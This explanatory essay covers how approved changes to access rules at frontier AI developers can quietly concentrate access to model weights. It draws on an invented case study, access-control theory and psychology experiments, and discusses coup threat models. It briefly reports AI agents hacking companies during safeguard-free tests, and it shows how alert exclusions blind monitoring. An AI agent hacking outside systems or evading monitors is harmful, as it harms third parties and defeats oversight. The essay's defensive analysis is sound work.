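# How Individually Approved Changes Can Erode Access Restrictions on Frontier AI Models

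## Who can reach a frontier model, and how the rules get changed

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. The companies that build them use rules and technical controls, called access restrictions, to limit who can copy a model, alter it, or use it with its safeguards off. These restrictions change often as staff join and projects start, and colleagues normally review each change. But a series of changes that each looked reasonable can leave people with access that nobody decided to give them.

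In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to a hole in its restrictions. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The contractors broke the rules to get in, but Anthropic was responsible for the missing filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap extended far beyond those few people. Nobody took a copy of a model, and Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning of it.

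Access can spread outwards to people far from the centre of the company, but it can also concentrate, so that one person or a few can carry out a restricted action without anyone else's agreement. Most ordinary security work deals with spread, and a change that reduces spread can make concentration worse.

### Copying a model and using it without safeguards

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training is the process of adjusting them. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic guards its weights because a thief could run the model on outside machines, where the company couldn't monitor it, for as long as a harmful project took. Further training can also remove a model's refusals, and Anthropic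 thinks this is probably easy.

People can also use a model with some of its safeguards off while the weights stay on the developer's machines. These safeguards include refusals learned in training and classifiers, which are separate filters that read requests and answers and block some of them. Developers switch safeguards off for their own purposes, especially testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's models were likewise running without their public monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests.

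Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain filters, but it keeps monitoring them and reserves the right to turn the filters on again. A developer can't take back access in this way once someone has a copy of the model file.

### The usual controls on weights

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve developers and lists security for model weights among the elements of their policies. Anthropic's 2025 document is specific enough to show what this means in practice. It describes the protections that the company switched on with the release of its Claude Opus 4 model, among them:

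- Roles. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "training engineer", and puts people in it, usually through groups. Each role should carry only the permissions that its work needs, a principle known as least privilege.
- Two-person control. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request.
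- Time limits. The permission ends automatically. Anthropic had already recommended this design in *Frontier Model Security*, a post of July 2023: nobody has standing access to critical systems, and people ask a coworker each time.
- Logging. A central system records security events, and software raises an alert when something looks unusual.
- Limits on outgoing data. Weights are big, so a slow connection to the outside buys time to notice a theft. At ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file would need about 28 hours to leave. Anthropic called its version preliminary.
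- Extra review for changes to the code that holds weights or runs the security systems, with a named team responsible for the most sensitive parts.

Programs that test a model or serve it to customers also have to read its weights. They do so through service accounts, which belong to software and have their own permissions. Anthropic describes its two-person rule as a rule for employees. A second person can't approve every read by a program that reads weights all day, so the security of the weights depends heavily on who can change what the program does.

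Anthropic's policy at the time put "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope. It defined them as people who already had access to the systems that process weights, or who could request it. Two-person control still constrains these people, but Anthropic did not commit to stopping them.

### From request to approval

Asking for access under the existing rules is a separate process from changing those rules. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described both in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024).

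Employees requested access through an internal service called AccessManager. An employee searched for the resource they wanted, and an AI model suggested a role that would give them access, to steer people away from broad, generic roles. The request then went to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Access to storage that held model weights needed several approvals and expired unless someone renewed it.

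OpenAI keeps its infrastructure settings as code, which is common in the industry, so changing a rule was much like ordinary programming. In such a system, text files record which groups can read which storage and which programs can reach the internet. To change a rule, an engineer edits a few lines and submits the edit, which then goes through automated checks and is read by colleagues. At OpenAI, more than one person had to approve an edit before it joined the version that the live systems follow. OpenAI wrote that its infrastructure usually changed several times a day.

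Routine work often requires changes to access rules. A new computing cluster needs storage rules, a new evaluation needs a service account, and a contractor needs an account for three months. OpenAI has said that research demands rapid changes to infrastructure, and that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions" with other controls to compensate. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do.

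Incidents and outside threats lead to further rule changes. OpenAI tightened its handling of sensitive information in 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model, according to a Financial Times story summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). After the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, OpenAI again raised the security standards for its research environments and paused some model runs, at what it called great cost and delay to research. Teams whose work has stopped presumably then request exemptions.

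Changes to a company's published policy go through a more formal process. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, senior safety, security and legal staff can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go before a board committee, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. This process does not cover an edit that adds one group to one storage rule, and the public has no comparable record of who gained or lost access through such edits.

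### How permissions add up

Security staff use the term "privilege creep" for the gradual build-up of access rights that were granted for a purpose and never removed. For example, an engineer who moves from the team that serves models to the team that tests them might keep the old permissions for a while in case former colleagues need help. If nobody removes them, and the same thing happens at the next move, the engineer ends up with three teams' permissions. Expiry dates help limit this build-up, as long as people don't renew permissions out of habit.

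Creep is harder to see when a person's rights don't all sit under one name, which is often the case. For example, one rule might let only a certain service account read the weights, while another lets anyone in the tools group edit the script that this account runs. Neither rule gives the tools group access to the weights, but any member can add a line to the script that copies the weights somewhere else, unless another control prevents it. Copying the weights is then part of that person's effective permission, meaning what they can actually do once all groups, roles, service accounts and exemptions are combined. Reading the rules one at a time won't reveal this, so someone has to follow every such chain to its end.

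There is a similar problem over time. Take a company with twelve people who can approve access to the weights. One leaves and nobody fills the place, another changes jobs, and after nine such changes three approvers remain. A reviewer who makes a step comparison sets the rules after a change beside the rules just before it. Each time, that reviewer finds one approver fewer. A baseline comparison sets the present rules beside a fixed earlier version that someone deliberately approved, and here it would show that three quarters of the approvers have gone. Judged by how far access has spread, each of the nine steps even looks like an improvement, since fewer people hold a sensitive power. (Counting approvers is crude. A better measure is the smallest sufficient group, the fewest people who, acting together, can carry out the restricted action.)

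Code review is a step comparison, because the reviewer sees the lines that changed. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, which made it quicker to re-review minor updates to proposals that people had already approved. This saves time on unimportant files, but it also makes the last approval the point of reference. OpenAI's framework provides for regular review of the access controls on unreleased models. Whether this catches drift depends on what the reviewers compare the controls with, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Baseline comparison is laborious, because after a year of normal work most differences from the baseline will be legitimate, and a person has to go through them to find the few that aren't.

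### Why access by a few insiders matters

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most developed argument for worrying about concentration. They argue that if everyone had AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, actors could keep each other in check, and a small group would still struggle to take over a country. The danger they see comes from exclusive access, where a few people have far stronger capabilities than everyone else.

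Davidson and colleagues expect access to frontier models to narrow, partly because rising costs and government centralisation will leave fewer developers at the frontier, and partly because access will narrow within each company. At the time of writing, many employees could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to restrict this as models grow more dangerous, so that even employees lose full access. But the restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability. Automation could also narrow access. Researchers need powerful models to do their work, and once AI systems do that work, perhaps only the leaders will still have access. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to adopt security that holds against senior executives as well as outsiders, and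 to share capabilities with several independent parties.

One objection is that exclusive access gives a group little power unless its models are well ahead of everyone else's. If several developers were close together, a handful of people inside one company would face rivals and governments with tools almost as good. Davidson and colleagues partly agree. They think the risk is significantly higher with a single leading project, though still serious with several, and say it depends on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025.

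Some gap between insiders and the public clearly exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and did not plan to release it. But the objection depends on the gap between insiders at one company and insiders at another, and neither example establishes how large that gap is.

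Concentrated access is a concern even for readers who don't accept the coup scenario. A person who can copy the weights without anyone else's help can also sell them, or lose them to someone who steals that person's credentials. Davidson and colleagues mostly consider a leader who demands access. A person could also gain the same access gradually without ever demanding it, so no one would have an occasion to refuse.

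### The public record

Most of what outsiders know about internal access comes from the developers' descriptions, and developers deliberately leave some things out. OpenAI, for instance, withholds the details of how it detects attempts to take model weights.

Reuters gave a different view in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which AsiaOne carried in November. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI: Reuters reveals internal security alerts* (2026),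 three sources also told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal testing tools had not always gone through regular security review.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews the testing tools periodically. One of the sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another said that OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

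The sources are anonymous and partly describe the past, but five people gave a consistent account of how the code was stored, which is decent evidence on that point. OpenAI disputed the account's importance more than its accuracy. The sources describe wide access to code and documents, which has little bearing on whether a few people at OpenAI could copy the weights on their own. The point about unreviewed changes is more relevant, since a change that skips security review doesn't get even a step comparison.

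There is no publicly known case of a series of approved changes giving a small group access to a developer's model weights. The closest incidents, such as the one with Anthropic's contractors, involved the use of models without safeguards, and in those incidents access spread. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Developers keep the relevant permission settings and access logs private, and a person who gained access through approved changes would have broken no rule and set off no alarm.

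## A worked example: five approved changes and their combined effect

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, keeps the weights of its best model in a protected store, a part of its storage system with its own access rules. Twelve people are listed as allowed to request a copy of the weights for use elsewhere, and two others on the list must approve each request. Any three of the twelve can therefore get a copy out together, but no two people can, so the smallest sufficient group is 3.

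An edit to the access rules, or to a program that handles the weights, also takes three people: an author and two reviewers. Over eight months, Larkfield approves five changes in this way. (The example leaves out the administrators who run the underlying machines. A real company would have to count them too.)

### The changes and the reasons for them

Larkfield wants to test the model for dangerous capabilities every night. Change A gives a service account permission to read the weights so that it can load the model. It also lets the account write to the ordinary storage used by the researchers who study the results, which is outside the protected store. The reviewers consider giving forty researchers access to the protected store instead, and reasonably decide that this would be worse. The account could now copy the weights out of the protected store, but it only runs the scripts in its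 job list, and editing those scripts still takes three of the twelve.

The tests change almost daily, though, and the twelve are busy and know little about them. Change B lets the five engineers on the evaluation team edit the jobs if one of the other four reviews the edit. Most teams at Larkfield already review their code like this. None of the five is on the list of twelve, but any two of them can now edit a job so that it copies the weights to ordinary storage.

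Then a job breaks the night before a release, when only one engineer is awake. Change C lets the team's three most senior engineers publish an urgent fix immediately and ask for a review the next day. Each of the three can now copy the weights alone, and although the review might reveal the copy, it would be too late to undo it.

Larkfield's monitoring software raises an alert whenever a lot of data leaves the protected store. The evaluation account loads the whole model many times a night, which sets off about 300 false alerts a week, so the security analysts have started closing alerts unread. Change D excludes the account's traffic from the alerts. The analysts go back to reading the others, which is a gain, but the software will no longer raise an alert if someone copies the model through this account.

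Finally, someone has to confirm every quarter that each member of the evaluation team still needs their permissions. Until now, a central administrator who doesn't know the team has done this and has approved everyone each time. Change E gives the job to the team's lead, who knows what each person works on. The lead is also one of the three people who can skip review, so the change lets the lead confirm their own need for that permission.

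| Point in time | Smallest sufficient group | People able to act alone | Names on the official list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| After A | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| After B | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| After C | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| After D | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| After E | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Throughout the five changes, the official list correctly names the twelve people who may request a copy. But an auditor who used it to find out who can copy the weights would miss the three people who can do so most easily.

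Access has spread to more people and become concentrated in smaller groups. Seventeen people now have a part in some working route to the weights, up from twelve. At the start, 220 groups of three could get a copy out, and no smaller group could. Change B made this possible for ten pairs of engineers, and change C let three of those engineers do it alone. A company that worried only about spread would see five extra people, all colleagues with a good reason to run tests, and might well accept that.

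Changes A, B and C are all needed to reduce the group to 1. Without A, the engineers can edit only jobs that never touch the weights. Without C, they need each other's agreement, and C makes no sense without B. Changes D and E don't affect the number, but they make the situation a good deal worse in ways that counting people doesn't capture. D makes a copy harder to notice, and E makes it less likely that anyone will withdraw the permission.

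The order of the changes also affects which one looks dangerous. Suppose Larkfield had made B and C first, while the evaluation account ran harmless jobs on public data. Neither would have affected the weights, and A would then have taken the group from 3 to 1 in a single step. The text of A would have been the same, so its reviewers would have had to look up who could edit the account's jobs, and under what conditions, to see the difference.

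Larkfield's managers might say they trust these three engineers completely, and that trust may be justified. They could have chosen to give three senior people this power, but they never considered whether to do so.

### Why step comparisons can work in principle and fail in practice

Let E(t) be the effective permissions at Larkfield after change t, with changes A to E numbered 1 to 5 and E(0) as the starting point. Each item in E(t) pairs a group of people with something they can do together under the rules at that time. The pair "the lead alone, copy the weights" is in E(5) but not in E(0).

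Take any such pair, x, that is in E(n) but not in E(0). Go through E(1), E(2) and so on, and stop at the first one that contains x. There must be one, since E(n) contains it. Call it E(k). Then E(k−1) doesn't contain x, because E(k) was the first that did, or because k−1 is 0. So x appeared at change k, and anyone who compared E(k) with E(k−1) would find it. In symbols, where "\" means "without" and "∪" combines sets:

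E(n) \ E(0) ⊆ [E(1) \ E(0)] ∪ [E(2) \ E(1)] ∪ … ∪ [E(n) \ E(n−1)]

For the lead's power to copy the weights, k is 3.

A step comparison of true effects therefore detects every gain, however slowly the permissions drift, and by the same argument in reverse, every loss. Detecting losses matters because concentration can result from losses alone, as when approvers leave and nobody replaces them.

E(t) describes a single moment, so it can miss access that someone gains in stages. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes a purchasing clerk, Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Someone at an AI developer could similarly keep an encrypted copy of the weights from one job and get access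 to the key in the next. To cover such cases, E(t) has to include what people already possess as well as what the current rules let them do.

Even if step comparisons can work, Larkfield's reviewers might miss the problem, partly because they read rules, and the text of a rule often gives little idea of its effect. Change C might be a single line that adds three names to a group called "urgent-fix", with no mention of weights.

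Even a complete set of rules can be hard to read. Say a company wants to admit evaluation staff and on-call staff but no contractors. It could write two rules, one permitting evaluation staff who aren't contractors and the other doing the same for on-call staff. Or it could write three rules that permit evaluation staff, permit on-call staff and deny contractors, with a setting that makes denials override permissions. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, show that two policies with these structures permit the same accesses. By their definitions, if the setting were switched so that permissions override denials, the third rule would have no effect. Contractors on the evaluation team would get in, though a reviewer would see the same three rules as before.

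Conditions inside a rule can also mislead, because software may check them only when it grants access. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) gives the example of a rule that lets an administrator give a graduate student access to room 1.02 only if she doesn't have access to room 2.01. Her graduate status comes from a group that can inherit access to room 2.01 from a more junior group. She can still end up with access to both rooms if she gets room 1.02 first and someone then adds room 2.01 to the junior group.

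Reviewers may also apply a threshold to each change. If Larkfield required a senior manager's approval for any change that reduced the size of the smallest sufficient group by two or more, none of these five changes would need it. B and C each reduce the size by one. The argument above guarantees that a gain appears at some step, but that gain may look small.

At a large company, no one reviewer is likely to see all five changes. The storage team would review A, the owners of the evaluation code B and C, the monitoring team D, and whoever manages staff accounts E. Each could review its own part carefully and still miss the combined effect. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, make the same point about organisations with many administrators, whose changes can interact in ways that none of them intended. Armando and Ranise (2010),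 in *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies*, think it almost impossible for a person to foresee these interactions, because the changes can happen in so many orders.

### Whether permitted changes can leak a right

So far, the smallest sufficient group has depended only on what people can do under the present rules. But some people can also change the rules to give themselves access. If Larkfield had required only one reviewer for a rule change, two people could have given themselves access to the weights on the first day, so the true figure would have been 2.

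Computer scientists have studied this problem for fifty years. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents access rights as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object, such as "read" or "own".

A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a list of operations. There are six kinds of operation: enter a right in a cell, delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it. If Sam owns a file called Data, Sam can use it to enter "read" in Joe's cell for Data.

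Harrison and colleagues then ask whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could enter a particular right in a cell that didn't already contain it. They call this a leak, and a system is "safe" for that right if no leak is possible. Not every leak is bad, since sharing a file counts as one. To get a useful answer, you first remove the people you trust not to give the right away, and then ask whether anyone else could leak it.

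They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It was already known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that a table of rights can imitate any of these machines:

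- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which "owns" the subject for the next cell. This keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol written in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject where the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and enters others. If the machine moves onto fresh tape, the command also creates a new subject.

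The right that represents the final state then leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could determine safety for every system could also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. There is even one set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the question can be answered for systems in which each command carries out only one operation. In such a system, a command that creates a file can't also record who owns it, so every new file starts out blank and one new subject can stand in for all the others. The shortest leak therefore takes at most about g(s+1)(o+1) commands, where g is the number of kinds of right, s the number of subjects and o the number of objects, and a computer can check every sequence of commands up to that length. But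 real systems usually need to create a file and set its owner in the same command, and Harrison and colleagues said that this result was of little use on its own.

The problem is also decidable for a system in which nobody can create new subjects or objects, because the table can take only a finite, though possibly enormous, number of forms. Harrison and colleagues showed that this case is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

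The phrase "where it wasn't before" is ambiguous. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li point out that "before" could mean just before the command or at the start. The 1976 definition uses the first meaning, so it counts a leak when a user loses a right and then regains it, even though the user ends up with nothing new. The 1976 proof for one-operation commands ignored deletions, which is an error under that definition. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and showed that the original works if "before" means "at the start", which they think is probably what Harrison and colleagues intended.

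These two meanings correspond to a step comparison and a baseline comparison. Tripunitara and Li note that a system can reach a bad state only through a bad change, but that not every bad change leads to one. The first point repeats the argument about E(t). The second means that step comparisons will produce some false alarms, for instance when an engineer goes on leave, loses access and gets it back.

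When no algorithm can decide whether a system is safe, a search can still find leaks. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor, 2017) describes a method that first maps where one command grants a right that another requires, then tries sequences of commands along those paths. Any leak it finds is real, and the administrators can see how it came about, but they can't conclude that the system is safe just because the search hasn't found one.

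### Roles, and who can reach them

Most companies assign permissions through roles, so researchers have studied a narrower version of the problem. In this version, administrators can add people to roles and remove them, under fixed rules about who can make these changes and which roles a person must already have. Role reachability is the problem of determining whether a given person could ever end up in a given role.

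Armando and Ranise use an example with three rules for assigning roles:

- A manager can make someone a project lead if that person is an engineer and works full-time.
- Someone in human resources can give anyone the full-time role.
- Someone in human resources can give anyone the part-time role.

Alice is a part-time engineer, Bob is a manager, and Carol works in human resources. Bob can make Alice a project lead only after Carol gives her the full-time role, so the promotion takes two steps. Carol might not realize that she has helped to appoint a project lead. These rules would also let Alice be full-time and part-time at once, because the second rule adds a role without removing the other.

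Forbidding anyone to hold both roles is an obvious fix and makes sense as policy, but it can make the analysis much harder. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* shows how the difficulty depends on the rules. If rules only require people to have certain roles, and no roles exclude each other, removing a role never helps. A computer can therefore keep adding roles to a person until it can't add any more, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the policy.

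Order matters when there are exclusions, which are rules that require a person not to have a certain role. A person may have to give up one role to get a second, use the second to get a third, and then take back the first. If administrators can also remove roles, the shortest route to a role can be exponentially long, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. If they can only add roles, a route can't have more steps than there are roles. The problem is then NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed route quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Jha and colleagues also identify an easy case, in which the rules place no conditions on the person receiving the role, and say that the Oracle database works this way.

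In the version closest to Larkfield's problem, Jha, Li and colleagues (2005) ask in *Security Analysis and Administrative Insider Threat Assessment in Role-Based Access Control* whether some set of k insiders, acting together, could bring about a state that the organisation wants to rule out. The lowest k that works is the size of the smallest sufficient group when people can change the rules as well as use them. In their bank branch example, at least three administrators would have to collude before one employee could be both a cashier and a loan officer. Solving this problem takes hardly more memory than solving reachability, because a computer can check the possible sets of k insiders one at a time.

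Finding the smallest sufficient group can be hard even if the rules stay fixed. Li and colleagues study policies under which no k−1 users together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task, so the smallest sufficient group must have at least k users. They prove that directly checking whether such a policy holds is coNP-complete. Finding one group of fewer than k users who together hold all the permissions shows that the policy fails, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no such group exists.

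For a developer, though, k is usually two or three. Larkfield has 17 relevant people, who form 833 groups of three or fewer. A company with a thousand relevant employees would have about 167 million such groups. A computer can check that many, and most would include nobody with any access to the weights.

### What the theory implies for a real company

Despite the 1976 result, a company may still be able to know whether its access rules are safe. Harrison and colleagues made this point by comparing their result with one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people routinely write grammars and prove them unambiguous. Likewise, a company needs an answer only for its own rules.

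A company can also ask the much easier question of what people can do today. A program can find E(t) by following chains of permissions under rules that don't change while it runs, so none of the undecidability results apply. This calculation is enough to produce the Larkfield table above, and a program that repeated it for each proposed change would have shown the group falling to 1 before anyone approved change C.

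Working out what people could do by changing the rules is harder, but may often be feasible. Jha and colleagues tested two existing analysis tools on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. Neither tool could solve a randomly generated policy with 100 roles and 250 rules until a program removed the rules irrelevant to the question. That left 20 rules, and both tools then finished in under a second. In another test, the forbidden state was at least 22 changes away from the start, and both tools found it in a fraction of a second after the same clean-up. On a policy with 25 roles and 79 rules, however, one tool took 73 seconds and the other ran out of memory.

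These figures are encouraging, especially as computers have improved so much since then. But Jha and colleagues wrote their test policies by hand or generated them at random. A frontier developer's rules may be far more complex, so it's hard to know how well such tools would work on them.

Reachability analysis also addresses a different problem from Larkfield's. It checks whether people could use the existing rules to gain access they shouldn't have. At Larkfield, nobody was trying to gain such access, and the reviewers changed the rules. Running the safety test at the start would not have helped predict the drift. The result would have been "safe" if the analyst assumed that the reviewers would never give access away, because nobody else could change anything. Without that assumption, it would have been "unsafe", because any author with two willing reviewers could approve a rule that opens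 the store to everyone.

Jha and colleagues deal with this by assuming that only trusted people can change what a role permits, and that those people run the analysis first and make only changes that pass. Change A at Larkfield also changed what a role permits, and the people who made it were trustworthy, but they didn't run any analysis. The analysis is therefore most useful to a company that runs it on every proposed change.

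The answer can also go out of date. Armando and Ranise note that with many tools, a proof for 1,000 users and 150 roles no longer applies if either number changes. They developed a method that works for any number of users and roles, but it restricts some of the conditions that rules can contain. Without such a method, a developer that hires every week would have to repeat the analysis each time someone joined.

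The biggest obstacle is probably describing the system completely. By design, the 1976 model leaves out what programs do. If an analyst at Larkfield omits the link between editing a script and using its account's permissions, the analysis will wrongly show that only the twelve can get at the weights. Change D wouldn't appear in a table of rights, because it affects what the analysts see and gives nobody a new right.

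Researchers have proposed many access schemes whose safety is easy to check, but Jha and colleagues acknowledge that companies have mostly not adopted them, probably because the schemes are either too simple to be useful or too obscure to use. So a developer today most likely relies on people to read each change and notice when small changes add up.

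## What experiments show about noticing gradual change

Psychologists have often studied people who judge a long series of items one at a time, roughly as an access reviewer does. The participants judged jars of coins, coloured dots and research proposals, not access rules. The results don't fully match the popular story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

### The auditor experiment

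The experiment most like access review is also the least trustworthy. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people, mostly students, to act as a kind of auditor. Participants saw 16 photographs of a jar of pennies, one after another, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

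The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups saw identical estimates from then on, so the experiment could isolate the effect of a gradual rise compared with a sudden one.

Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they approved and nothing if they rejected it. But a computer checked one decision in ten, and an approver lost $5 if it found they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate that was this far off earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents on average, so approvers had little financial reason to choose either way. Gino and Bazerman wanted to imitate the situation of real auditors, who have reasons to please the companies they check.

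Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the sudden group 24%. In a second experiment with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12% over two rounds. Participants then made their own estimates and earned money only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 for the sudden group. People seem to have partly come to believe the inflated figures, though their own estimates stayed well below $14.

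There is now little reason to rely on these findings. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University put Francesca Gino on leave and asked for the retraction of four other papers over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued. Six of her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for their joint papers. The site's entry for the 2009 paper lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Her co-author on that paper, Max Bazerman, never had the raw data and doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the results.

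Bazerman also took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims."

The paper also contains a statistical error. For the comparison of 43% with 12%, it reports a test on 200 observations, but 74 people making two decisions each gives only 148. The published result is exactly what you get by treating the two percentages as counts out of 100. A corrected test would still have favoured the gradual group, so the error looks more like carelessness than a reason for the finding, but it does make the paper less credible.

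The 2009 paper deserves almost no weight because an attempt to replicate it failed. One failed replication can't prove that people notice gradual changes as well as sudden ones, but the claim that they notice gradual changes less well needs other evidence.

### Gradual wrongdoing by the person who benefits

Some independent evidence comes from research on people's own cheating. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) tested whether small offences lead to larger ones. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved three rounds of maths problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. The researchers later used hidden codes on the papers to work out who had taken too much.

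One group of students could earn 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group could earn nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third, and a third group could earn $2.50 throughout. The students whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. The group on constant pay had just as many chances to cheat, so earlier opportunities to cheat can't fully explain the difference.

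According to the researchers' figures, quoted by Big Think, half of the gradual group cheated in the first round for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last for $2.50. In the group that had no chance to cheat until the last round, about 30% did. If the three groups were about the same size, the gap between 60% and 30% is about seven students, so the result needs to be tested with larger samples. Experiments on bribery have even found the reverse, with people more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had committed minor corruption first.

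Even if the effect is real, it applies only loosely to access rules. A cheating student knows that taking the money is wrong and has to find an excuse, whereas the reviewers in the Larkfield example had a good reason for each change. Research on cheating may be more relevant to someone who deliberately asks for a little more access each month, but it is more about how that person justifies the requests than whether the reviewer notices them.

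### Standards that move with the mix of cases

There is much better evidence that people's standards shift as they work through a series, but the best-known result is that they can become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues had 84 Harvard students act as a research ethics board. Each student read 240 short proposals and approved or rejected them one by one. A separate group of online raters had already scored the proposals, and the researchers used those scores to sort them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

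At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. That proportion stayed the same for half the students, but for the rest it began to fall after 96 proposals and ended at about 4%. As unethical proposals became rarer, the second group came to reject more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start, while the first group's standards hardly changed.

Levari and colleagues found the same thing with simpler material. In their first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and decided whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple ones blue. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't remove the effect, nor did telling them to be consistent and paying them for it. The effect appeared whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly.

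The effect also runs in reverse. When the researchers raised the proportion of blue dots from 6% to 50%, a group of 22 students became less willing to call a dot blue. This is more worrying for a fast-growing company, because if requests for broad access become common, reviewers may see them as normal and object only to the most extreme. If a clean-up then makes such requests rare, the same reviewers might question requests they used to approve.

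A stricter reviewer probably helps keep access from spreading to too many people. Whether strictness also helps keep access from concentrating in too few hands depends on what the reviewer is strict about. Someone who has learned to look for too many names on a list may just press harder for cuts. None of the experiments tested anything like this. But people can only widen an idea of a problem that they already have, so a reviewer who has never thought of a short list as a risk would not start to see it as one just by becoming stricter.

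The basic colour result seems solid. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that two further experiments reproduced it. How far the result extends to social judgments is less certain. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change: Universal or Context-Dependent?* notes that in some findings the effect varies with the social context.

### Feedback and routine approval

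Airport security studies had long shown the opposite effect. In a simulated baggage check, people missed many more guns and knives when these were in 2% of bags than when they were in half. The searchers had become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon, whereas the students on the mock ethics board had become more willing to call an ambiguous proposal unethical.

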